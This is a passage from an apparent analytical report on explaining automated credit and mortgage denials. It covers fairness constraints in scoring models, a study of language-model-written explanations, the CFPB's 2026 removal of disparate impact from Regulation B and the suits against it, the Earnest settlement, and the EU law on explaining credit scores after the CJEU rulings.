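| Independent changes, strongest | 60% | 0.722 | $7,131 | 10.3% |
| Causal, weakest | 91% | 0.669 | $8,770 | 3.7% |
| Causal, strongest | 96% | 0.650 | $8,899 | 4.0% |

Fang and colleagues found a gap in effort between women and men even when the model approved them at almost equal rates. The penalty for independent changes reduced the gap by 60% with little loss of accuracy, but even the weakest causal penalty cut the return (interest revenue minus expected losses, as a share of unexpected losses) by about two thirds. In a second test with a different type of linear model, the causal penalty reduced the gap by 60–70% and left accuracy broadly stable, so its effect on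 performance may depend on the model.

A smaller gap does not necessarily make approval easier for anyone. Suppose two rejected women need efforts of 1 and 3, and rejected men need 1.5 on average. If the lender also rejects a third woman who needs only 0.5, the women's average falls from 2 to 1.5 and the gap disappears. Fang and colleagues think something similar may have happened with the first penalty, because the model seemed to reject more borderline applicants.

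The gap can also shrink because S rises, which lowers everyone's measured effort. This may explain much of the causal result. The gap in averages fell by 91%, but one measure of how far the women's and men's distributions differ, which does not depend on S, fell only from 0.126 to 0.108. The original gap was also uncertain because it varied greatly between runs.

The effort figures depend heavily on how the lender scales and weights the features. For one rejected borrower with an income of $92,000, the method produced five plans, all requiring a co-borrower. One plan also required about $7,000 more income and another required $99,000 more. Their measured efforts were almost identical, at 0.159 and 0.160, though few applicants would consider the two plans equally hard. Fang and colleagues say that a gap in effort is not by itself evidence of unfairness, and a lender would do better to use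 it to find cases worth examining than to train a model on it.

### Reasons written by language models

Some lenders may want to replace the short phrases in their notices with fuller explanations. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, November 2026) tested whether language models can accurately turn Shapley values into such text, and whether the text differs between social groups.

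They used four datasets, including German credit, and sampled 100 people from each who had received an unfavourable prediction. The prediction models did not use protected characteristics. Five language models then received each person's details, the three features with the largest Shapley values, and the averages for people with favourable predictions. The researchers generated each explanation with the person's protected characteristics included, withheld, and swapped for another group's. These are the results for German credit with the characteristics included:

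| Language model | Direction of each feature's effect correct | Order of importance correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 84% |
| GPT-4.1 | 93% | 93% |
| Mistral Large | 81% | 72% |
| Ministral 14B | 68% | 70% |
| GPT-4o mini | 61% | 74% |

In most errors of direction, the text presented a feature that had helped the applicant as a reason for the denial. An adverse action notice with such an error would give the applicant a false reason. In the German data, having no checking account counted in an applicant's favour, but GPT-4o mini never described it that way.

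Van den Bulck and colleagues ranked the features by the absolute size of their Shapley values, so some of the three favoured the applicant. Lenders could avoid much of this problem by first dropping features with negative Shapley values, as Nair and colleagues advise.

The text did differ between groups. GPT-4o mini tended to name the checking account as the most important feature whether or not it was. As a result, it identified the top feature correctly for 65% of women and 90% of men. Ministral 14B wrote more negatively about women's finances, even when the prompt said they were men. GPT-4o mini became more negative about older applicants when the researchers changed their age to 25.

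Some differences between groups remained even with a more accurate language model. For 38% of non-white applicants and 12% of white applicants in the law school data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added a statement that race and sex had played no role. Explanations were limited to 250 words, and those with this statement covered fewer of the applicant's other features. Withholding the protected characteristics almost eliminated such statements, but did not fix errors caused by the financial details. Only the two most accurate models, with those characteristics withheld, showed no significant differences between groups. With 100 people per dataset, the study could have missed smaller differences.

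For a mortgage lender, a fixed phrase for each group of features is safer, because the lender can check every phrase once and use the same wording for everyone. Longer text may be easier for people to understand. Van den Bulck and colleagues cite earlier work in which non-experts found such explanations easier to understand than raw Shapley values, but they did not test their own on applicants. People may also be more likely to believe a false explanation if it is fluent and easy to follow. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* adds that no existing fairness measure captures whether different groups can understand and act on explanations equally well.

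## The 2026 rewrite of Regulation B and what still binds a mortgage lender

A US lender must give reasons for a denial even if its model is fair. Whether it must also look for a fairer model depends largely on disparate-impact law. The CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B in a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which appeared on April 22 and took effect on July 21. The change matters less for mortgages than for other loans because the Fair Housing Act and some state laws still prohibit disparate impact.

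### What the CFPB changed

Regulation B had recognised disparate impact since 1977, under the name "effects test". One sentence in § 1002.6(a) stated that Congress intended the test to apply to decisions about creditworthiness. An official comment gave the example of a minimum income for an overdraft, which might exclude more women and minority applicants but would probably be lawful if income at that level was related to creditworthiness.

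The CFPB deleted the sentence and the comment and added a statement that ECOA does not provide for the effects test. A lender using neutral criteria now breaks the rule only if it intentionally uses them as proxies for a protected characteristic. The agency also deleted a warning that neutral factors in a credit score could be challenged for their effects.

Another change restricts special purpose credit programmes, which lend to people who would otherwise be refused. For-profit lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide eligibility. For other protected characteristics, such as age, they must have evidence that each participant would have been refused credit because of that characteristic. A for-profit lender that wants to narrow a racial gap in approvals has therefore lost the most explicit way to do so, and a fairer scoring model is one of the few options left.

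The third change narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying. The ban now covers only statements that would lead a reasonable person to believe the lender would treat them worse because of a protected characteristic.

The CFPB did not change § 1002.9, the section on denial notices. One commenter claimed that lenders would have to revise their notices, and the agency replied that the rule created no new obligations. Accurate reasons for a denial may still help an applicant discover a disparate impact, but the applicant will usually need a law other than ECOA to challenge it if the new rule governs the conduct.

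### Why the CFPB reads ECOA as requiring intent

The CFPB's argument rests on a test from *Inclusive Communities*, the 2015 case in which the Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. A discrimination law covers disparate impact if its text refers to the consequences of actions as well as the mindset of the people who take them, and if that reading fits the law's purpose. These are the provisions the agency compared:

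| Provision | Subject | Key words | Does it cover disparate impact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Rights Act, § 703(a)(2) | Employment | "otherwise adversely affect" | Yes |
| Age Discrimination in Employment Act, § 4(a)(2) | Employment | "otherwise adversely affect" | Yes |
| Age Discrimination in Employment Act, § 4(a)(1) | Employment | "otherwise discriminate against any individual" | No |
| Fair Housing Act, § 804(a) | Sales and rentals | "otherwise make unavailable" | Yes |
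| Fair Housing Act, § 805(a) | Mortgages and other property transactions | "discriminate against any person" | Yes |
| ECOA, § 701(a) | Credit | "discriminate against any applicant" | The Supreme Court has not decided |

Most of the table supports the CFPB. Where the Court has accepted disparate impact claims, the statute's text usually mentions an effect on someone, but ECOA's text does not. The exception is the Fair Housing Act's section on mortgages, which is worded much like ECOA.

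The CFPB explains the exception by pointing to other parts of the Fair Housing Act. In a 1979 case about school funding, the Court had read a plain ban on discrimination as covering effects because a neighbouring clause expressly covered them. The mortgage section also exempts property appraisers who consider factors other than race, sex and other protected traits. That exemption would be pointless if the section prohibited only intentional discrimination, since an appraiser who considers other factors is not discriminating intentionally. ECOA's exemptions, by contrast, permit conduct that could otherwise be disparate treatment, such as asking about marital status for certain purposes or using age in a statistically sound scoring system.

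The argument is reasonable, but it relies heavily on the appraisal exemption. The CFPB concedes in a footnote that Congress added that exemption well after it passed the mortgage section. If the section already covered disparate impact before then, its wording was no clearer than ECOA's. The agency could reply that the Court was interpreting the Fair Housing Act as amended.

### The objections

The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted its proposal without changes. Some opponents complained that a 30-day comment period over Thanksgiving was too short for a rule that had stood for almost fifty years. The agency took the number and depth of the comments as proof that people had had enough time.

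Several legal objections concerned ECOA's wording. Consumer groups noted that the law prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" race, a phrase the Supreme Court used in *Griggs*, the 1971 case that established disparate impact in employment law. Congress passed ECOA three years later and presumably knew the case. The CFPB replied that *Griggs* used "on the basis of" and "because of" interchangeably, so the choice of phrase proves little.

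Commenters also pointed out that under ECOA's punitive damages clause, a court considers how far the lender's violation was intentional, which implies that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB answered that the clause might refer to different degrees of intent, including reckless disregard for the law. A simpler answer is that ECOA also requires denial notices, which a lender can get wrong by accident, so the clause would make sense even if ECOA did not cover disparate impact.

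The opponents' best evidence is the legislative history. A 1976 Senate report stated that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices, and named *Griggs* as a guide. The CFPB accepts that the legislative reports support this reading but considers them too weak to override the statute's text. Some of the CFPB's supporters added that the reports came two years after Congress wrote the ban on discrimination. Lower courts have not settled the matter. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have found that ECOA covers disparate impact, with little analysis of the text, and two have assumed it without deciding. The Supreme Court later vacated one of the two decisions that found coverage, on other grounds.

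Many commenters worried about complex scoring models in particular, because intent is hard to prove when a model learns its own rules, and a racial gap can arise without anyone intending it. The CFPB replied that Congress had made that choice. It also said that liability for disparate impact could discourage lenders from using AI to expand credit, but offered no measurements to support this. Fuster and colleagues' simulation of the mortgage market lends some support to both sides. Flexible models led lenders to approve slightly more applicants but widened racial differences in interest rates.

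The CFPB also argued that fear of disparate impact claims pushes lenders to balance outcomes by race, which could be unconstitutional. Opponents objected that the proposal gave no examples of this, though some of the fairness constraints described earlier could qualify.

The agency's estimate of costs and benefits is mostly qualitative. It expected lenders to save money on testing models and evaluating alternatives, but had no data to calculate how much. It put the one-time cost of updating policies and training staff at no more than $5,600 to $9,600 per lender. It also acknowledged that some consumers might be denied credit or pay more for it, but thought the harm would be limited because lenders must still obey the Fair Housing Act and state law.

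One commenter objected that lenders cannot save money by changing their practices if other laws lead them to keep those practices. The CFPB replied that the rule allows savings but does not guarantee them, and that lenders would benefit from cheaper examinations either way. The savings are likely to be small for mortgage lenders, because a lender that stops testing its model would be less likely to detect a disparate impact but would still be liable for it under the Fair Housing Act.

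### The challenges in court

Opponents have filed two lawsuits. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) filed the first in Washington, D.C., on May 27, together with the nonprofit Rise Economy and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI (NFHA, *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2026). Both companies sell fair lending analysis, so the rule threatens their business, which may help them show the injury a plaintiff needs to sue.

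According to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule eliminating disparate-impact* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that the rule is arbitrary, contradicts ECOA and exceeds the CFPB's authority, and that the CFPB skipped required procedures. They also challenge the appointment of the acting director, who signed the rule.

The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations filed the second suit in Massachusetts on October 29, three months after the rule took effect. Rouzer reports that the suit challenges all three changes. The CFPB designed the changes to be severable, so a court could strike down one and leave the others in place.

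Even if the rule survives, courts can read ECOA differently, because the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright* requires them to interpret statutes without deferring to an agency. An applicant can bring a disparate impact claim under ECOA and ask a judge to reject the CFPB's reading. But ECOA protects lenders that follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later invalidates it. A lender that relied on the 2026 text should therefore have a good defence under ECOA for that period. The defence does not extend to the Fair Housing Act.

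### One lending policy under the remaining laws

Suppose Dana's lender stops making mortgages of less than $100,000. In the past, 20% of its Black applicants and 8% of its white applicants asked for less than that. The new minimum would rule out applicants like these before anyone looked at their credit.

Under the new Regulation B, the minimum is lawful unless the lender adopted it to exclude Black borrowers. A manager's email giving that reason would be strong evidence of disparate treatment. The gap of 12 percentage points might support such a claim but would probably not be enough by itself. Industry commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that statistics alone cannot prove disparate treatment, but the agency left the question to the courts.

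Under the Fair Housing Act, the plaintiff does not need the email. The plaintiff would show that the minimum causes the gap, and the lender might answer that small loans earn less but cost almost as much to process as large ones. The plaintiff could then propose a modest fee on small loans to cover the cost without turning anyone away.

A scoring model is harder to challenge in this way. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to identify a policy that causes the disparity, not just show a statistical gap. The causal link is obvious for a minimum loan size, but a model may combine hundreds of features. A court might treat the whole model as the policy, or it might ask which features produce the gap, in which case the plaintiff would need an analysis that divides the gap among them. For the final step, the plaintiff would need an actual alternative model, which is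 difficult to build without the lender's data.

The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) enforces the Fair Housing Act and set out the steps of a disparate impact claim in a 2013 rule. In January, HUD (2026) proposed removing its disparate impact rules. Lehman (2026), in *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*, still described this as a proposal in late April and explained that removing the rules would leave courts to decide, without regulatory guidance, when such claims can succeed. HUD cannot repeal the Supreme Court's decision, so the claims would survive, but they might become less predictable because different courts could require different evidence.

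Enforcement is changing faster than the law. The National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* reports that the federal government will prioritize claims of intentional discrimination. A mortgage lender with a large unexplained gap between groups now faces less risk of federal action, but private plaintiffs and states can still sue. This could weaken testing, since examinations motivate it more than lawsuits do, according to Black and colleagues.

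### State law and unfair practices

In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general published guidance saying they would continue to enforce civil rights protections in housing and lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). State enforcement also applies to national banks, although they answer mainly to a federal supervisor. In *Cuomo v. Clearing House* (2009), which began with a New York inquiry into racial gaps in mortgage data, the Supreme Court held that a state attorney general may sue a national bank to enforce state fair lending law. However, the attorney general may not demand the bank's records before filing suit, which makes it harder to investigate a scoring model.

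The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's new disparate impact rule, one of the strictest state rules (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). It argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law prohibits, which is also the issue in the dispute over using race in training. The argument has some force if lenders can comply only by adjusting a model until the racial gap closes. It has little force against replacing a minimum loan size with a fee, because the fee would apply to everyone.

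Attorneys general can also use laws against unfair and deceptive practices. Under the federal version, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The definition does not require intent, and it fits a flawed scoring model quite well, since applicants cannot avoid an error they cannot see. In 2022 the CFPB told its examiners to treat discrimination as an unfair practice, even outside lending. A federal judge in Texas rejected this in 2023, ruling that Congress had not given the agency that power. The decision does not prevent states from using their own laws.

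An inaccurate denial notice is a more straightforward target because it is a false statement to a consumer. If a lender cites Dana's debts when the real reason was the small down payment, Dana may spend a year paying off a car loan without fixing the problem that led to the denial.

### The Earnest settlement

Massachusetts used both kinds of argument against Earnest, a company that makes and refinances student loans. In July 2025 the state's attorney general, Andrea Joy Campbell, announced a $2.5 million settlement.

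Her office objected to how Earnest built and used its model for refinancing decisions. One input was the average default rate of borrowers who had attended the applicant's college. According to the attorney general, this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, who were more likely to have attended colleges with high default rates. Upstart's use of college data had raised a similar concern, but Earnest had allegedly failed to test for disparate impact at all. The state also alleged that Earnest had trained models on past decisions that its staff had made with arbitrary discretion.

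A separate rule automatically denied some applicants because of their immigration status. Such a rule isn't part of the model's score, so a lender that tests only the score will miss it.

The state also alleged that Earnest's denial notices did not always give applicants the accurate reasons. A lender that uses automatic rules can easily make this mistake. If one rule denies an application before the model scores it, that rule is the only true reason for the denial, and attributions from the model would not explain it.

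Besides the payment, Earnest agreed to adopt written policies for its use of AI, test its models for unfair outcomes, set up internal oversight and report to the attorney general. Unlike the Upstart review, these terms did not require an outside monitor to publish its findings.

Mortgage lenders rarely consider which college an applicant attended, but they may use other group averages, such as the default rate in a neighbourhood. A lender that does so judges Dana by what the neighbours did, and neighbourhoods differ by race at least as much as colleges do. A state could challenge this under its own law on unfair practices, as Massachusetts did, and for a mortgage it could also use the Fair Housing Act. The lessons about testing automatic rules and reporting them accurately apply unchanged to mortgages.

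The settlement is a weak precedent because no court tested the allegations and the parties settled while Regulation B still recognised disparate impact. A lender in the same position today could argue that a practice permitted by federal rules should not count as unfair under state law. That argument would not help a lender that sent inaccurate notices, because the 2026 rule did not change the notice requirements.

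### Federal guidance on complex models

The CFPB has issued two circulars interpreting how existing law applies to denial notices when lenders use complex models. In Circular 2022-03, from May 2022, it told lenders that they may not use a model if its complexity prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons for a denial, and that they cannot defend themselves by saying they do not understand the model.

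In a footnote to the same circular, the CFPB observed that after-the-fact explanation methods approximate the model, that lenders must be able to validate the approximations, and that this may be impossible for less interpretable models. This is fair criticism of LIME, which did poorly in Blattner and Spiess's test. It applies less well to Nair and colleagues' method, which requires no approximation if the lender scores every hybrid applicant. The circular does not define accuracy or give guidance on choosing the reference applicants.

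Circular 2023-03, from September 2023, applies the rule against inexact checklist reasons to complex models. In one of the CFPB's examples, a model denies an applicant because of their profession. "Insufficient projected income" would probably not satisfy the rule, because the applicant would not learn that the lender had counted their profession against them. In another example, a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where they shop or what they buy. "Purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender might have to name the type of shop or product.

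This makes broad groups of features riskier for a lender, because a denial letter that names only the group may be too general. A lender could rank the groups first and then name the feature in each one that lowered the applicant's score the most.

The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so the current status of either circular is worth checking before relying on it. Withdrawal would mainly deprive applicants of a convenient document to cite. It would make little practical difference to lenders, because the duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from ECOA and Regulation B.

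### Checks on the model itself

Regulation B also allows a lender to use age to predict default only if its scoring system is statistically sound and does not count old age against an applicant. Under the CFPB's official comments, the lender must revalidate such a system often enough to keep it sound, for example by checking the delinquency rate in each band of scores. If Dana's lender expected 5% of last year's borrowers with 200 points to default but 8% did, it would have to adjust the scorecard. A lender that buys such a system from a vendor that built it on several lenders' loans must also validate the system on its own data once it has enough.

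Bank supervisors apply similar principles to models in general. Their approach dates from guidance that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued in 2011, which told banks to check that a model's design makes sense, monitor its performance and compare its predictions with what happened. The guidance also said that people who did not build the model should have the expertise and authority to challenge it, and that a bank remains responsible for models it buys. A bank that followed this advice would already have much of what it needs to test its denial reasons, including a record of the model's inputs and an independent team. But these checks concern accuracy and soundness, so a model can pass them all and still have a large racial gap.

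Property values are regulated separately because many lenders estimate them with automated models. In 2024, six federal agencies adopted quality standards for these models, including a requirement to comply with discrimination laws. The valuation can considerably affect the credit decision. If a model values Dana's $300,000 house at $285,000, the loan-to-value ratio rises from 92% to 97%, and Dana could lose points for an error unrelated to Dana's finances. The denial letter might cite the down payment, which would accurately explain the score but not reveal the error.

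Companies that buy mortgages can impose conditions on lenders by contract. Lenders that sell loans to Fannie Mae must promise that each loan complies with federal and state law, including ECOA and the Fair Housing Act. Freddie Mac has a similar requirement, and since March 2026 its guide has also required lenders that use AI to have policies for managing the risks, with clear responsibilities and regular audits. These conditions also bind independent mortgage companies, which bank supervisors do not examine. A lender that breaks its promises may have to buy the loan back, a sanction that lenders take seriously. But that sanction protects the company that bought the loan, and an applicant who was denied a loan, such as Dana, has to rely on the discrimination laws and the denial notice.

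## The European court ruling on explaining an automated credit score

In the European Union, a rejected applicant's strongest right to an explanation comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016, which covers far more than lending. Under Article 22, a company may make a fully automated decision that seriously affects a person only if the person explicitly consents, a law authorises it, or a contract makes it necessary. Article 15 then entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

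The GDPR does not define "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted the phrase in a case about a woman who wanted a phone contract. The court's interpretations bind national courts in every member state, so the ruling also applies to automated mortgage decisions.

### How a credit score became a decision

The CJEU first had to settle whether a credit bureau makes decisions. In 2018 a woman in Germany applied to TeamBank for a loan of €5,000. The credit bureau SCHUFA sent the bank a score of 85.96%, which counted as a "significantly increased to high risk", and the bank rejected her application. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, SCHUFA had no record of her having payment problems. It answered her questions with general information and kept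 its calculation secret.

On a narrow reading of Article 22, the applicant could not demand an explanation from either company. The bank had refused her credit without knowing how SCHUFA calculated her score, and SCHUFA had not made the decision. The CJEU (2023) closed this gap by holding that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duties under Article 22 then fall on the credit agency as well as the lender.

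German courts disagree about how heavily a lender must rely on a score for the score to count as an automated decision, according to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*. A court in Bamberg accepted that a score can be decisive without being the only reason for a refusal. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (LG Bayreuth, 2025), another regional court presumed that a company that pays for scores relies on them heavily, unless someone proves otherwise.

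This matters for mortgages because an underwriter often looks at the application too. Suppose Dana's lender were European. If it rejects everyone below 200 points without further review, Dana's denial is an automated decision. That is probably still true if an underwriter signs the rejections without reading the files. But if the underwriter reads every file and regularly approves people with 158 points, Article 22 probably does not apply.

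### The refused phone contract

In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet replied that it did not have to disclose more than it already had because of a protected trade secret.

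Dun & Bradstreet had disclosed to CK a score that showed very good credit, and had said that it gave equal weight to certain social and demographic data about her. Yet the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month.

In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the company had infringed the GDPR. CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling, but the city decided that the company had met its obligation, although it had told her nothing new. She went back to court, and the court appointed an expert to work out what a sufficient answer would contain. The expert listed four items:

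- the personal data that the company used, such as CK's date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

On Dana's scorecard, these would be the facts in the application, the rule for adding up points, Dana's points and the bands. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check whether the company's explanation was true. The Austrian court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required all this.

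### What a person must be told

The CJEU held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated system works and of the result in their own case. The GDPR explicitly mentions an explanation only in its preamble. The court derived the right from the purpose of Article 15, because people cannot effectively exercise their right to contest an automated decision unless they understand the reasons for it.

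The company must therefore explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and in plain language. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used and, according to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how it used them. The company must explain this even if its model is complicated, and the CFPB took the same position in its 2022 circular.

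A complex formula alone is not enough, nor is a detailed description of every step, because most people would not understand them. A printout of the several hundred trees in a boosted model would therefore fail. A points table is much simpler and might well be acceptable if the lender marked the applicant's own points. SCHUFA is moving in this direction, with a new score that adds up published points for 12 criteria instead of drawing on more than 250 factors. PPC Land reports that SCHUFA announced the score in April 2025.

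### Who decides what is secret

A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exception. In CK's case, a judge could inspect the other customers' scores and check the company's explanation without showing her those scores.

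Two weeks after the judgment, the Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade body for credit agencies. It warned that a general description of scoring would probably not be enough, that each answer must address the individual's case, and that it could fine companies that failed to comply.

### How national courts and authorities have applied the ruling

The SCHUFA case ended in the administrative court in Wiesbaden in late 2025, more than seven years after the bank had refused the loan. IHK Saarland's *Newsletter Datenschutz* (2026) reports that SCHUFA may keep its algorithm secret but must explain to the woman how it used her data. According to PPC Land, SCHUFA must rank the factors by their influence on her score, explain how changes to her data would have altered it, and explain why 85.96% counted as a high risk. It may keep its formulas and statistical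 comparison groups secret. The court permitted an appeal.

An Austrian case shows that a company cannot simply refer people to the credit agency for an explanation. An energy supplier sent a man a welcome email and then, within about a minute, a rejection on credit grounds. In September 2025, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025) gave both the supplier and the credit agency four weeks to explain how each input had influenced the score and what effect the score could have on a contract. It also barred the agency from calculating such scores for automated decisions about the man without his consent.

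In June 2026 Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), held that people have a right to an explanation only if there was an actual decision with serious effects on them, not merely because some company might have used the score. On the same day, according to PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules*, it held that macroeconomic figures in a scoring formula are not in themselves personal data. Neither limit would prevent a mortgage applicant whom a lender rejected because of a score from getting an explanation, although the lender might not have to disclose an input such as the unemployment rate.

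### Would a list of Shapley-based reasons be enough?

Lee fell 10 points short of approval. A typical American denial letter based on Lee's Shapley values would list the length of credit history and perhaps the debt-to-income ratio.

That would probably not satisfy the CJEU. Lee would not learn that the lender had also used income, the loan-to-value ratio and the payment record, and could not tell from "length of credit history" that the history was too short. The lender could easily fix both problems by listing every factor, including those that helped, and describing each one's effect in words. It should not send only the attributions, because most applicants would understand 0.9 in log-odds no better than the formula.

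The choice of reference applicants is harder to deal with. The model does not compare Lee with anyone. The lender adds the comparison afterwards, and a different comparison can change which factor ranks first. The lender should therefore tell the applicant which comparison it used.

The explanation also has to describe the procedure "actually applied". This requirement counts against the conditional version of the Shapley value, which can name a feature the model never used, and against LIME, which has performed poorly on complex models.

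### Would a counterfactual be enough?

The CJEU came close to endorsing counterfactuals when it suggested that the Austrian court could find it "sufficiently transparent and intelligible" to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. Lee's lender could write that it would have approved the loan if monthly debt payments had been about $125 lower. It can check this by scoring the altered application, without any reference applicants.

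From this sentence alone, though, Lee learns only that debt payments count, not that the two-year credit history lowered the score far more. If the credit bureau had lost track of an older account, Lee could find the mistake by requesting a copy of the data, a separate right under Article 15, but might see no reason to ask. The CJEU's remark also concerns whether such an explanation is clear, and the court still expects people to understand which of their data the company used. A lender that sent a single counterfactual would be taking a legal risk.

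A credit bureau can calculate how a change would affect the score, but it may not know whether the bank would then have approved the loan.

The safest explanation combines the two methods, much as the Wiesbaden court required of SCHUFA. The lender could do this in one paragraph. It would list the five facts it scored and say that, compared with people who only just passed, the short credit history hurt Lee most and the good payment record helped. It would then add that Lee would have passed with debt payments $125 lower or a credit history three years longer.

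### The rules written for mortgages, consumer credit and AI

If an underwriter genuinely assessed the file, the applicant has to rely on other laws. The Mortgage Credit Directive of 2014 requires a lender to tell a rejected applicant about the decision without delay and, where applicable, to say that it was based on automated processing. If the lender rejected the application because of a search in a credit database, it must also disclose the result and identify the database. But the directive does not require the lender to give reasons, so unless national law does, someone rejected for a high debt-to-income ratio may learn only that the application was rejected.

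The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 goes further, and member states were due to apply it from 20 November 2026. When a lender uses automated processing to assess creditworthiness, the consumer can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment and its logic, respond to it, and have a person review the decision. These rights apply even if the processing was not the sole or decisive basis for the decision, so there is no need to argue about how heavily the lender relied on a score. However, the directive excludes loans secured by a mortgage and loans for buying property, so a bank might owe a fuller explanation for refusing an unsecured loan than for refusing a mortgage.

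The AI Act of 2024 covers mortgages. It classifies AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, which brings duties including data quality, documentation and human oversight. Article 86 also gives people a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right can apply when a person makes the final decision based on the system's output. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

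The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 (Euronews, 2025), and the amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the category of systems that includes credit scoring.

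It is less clear whether the postponement also covers the right to an explanation. Article 86 is in a separate chapter from the main duties, so an applicant could argue that it has applied since August 2026. But the article covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the postponement was meant to delay the consequences of that status. A lender would therefore have a good argument that it owes no explanation under Article 86 before December 2027.

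### Compared with the American duty

| Law | Who must explain | When | What the applicant learns | Mortgages covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECOA and Regulation B (US) | The lender | Within 30 days of a completed application, or on request if the notice offers reasons | The principal reasons | Yes |
| GDPR | Whoever made the automated decision, including a credit bureau | On request, normally within a month | How the procedure used their data to reach the result | Yes, if the decision was automated |
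| Mortgage Credit Directive | The lender | Without delay | The rejection, any automated processing, and the database result if it was the cause | Yes |
| Consumer Credit Directive (2023) | The lender | On request | The logic of the assessment and its effect on the decision | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The company that uses the system | On request | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Yes, probably from December 2027 |

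The American duty is broader because it covers every denial, whether a model or a person made the decision, but a lender can meet it with a few phrases that do not explain how the factors affected the decision. If a model alone rejected Dana, European law would provide the better explanation, including the factors that helped Dana's application. But if an underwriter rejected Dana after reading the file carefully, an American lender would have to give the main reasons, while a European lender might give none.
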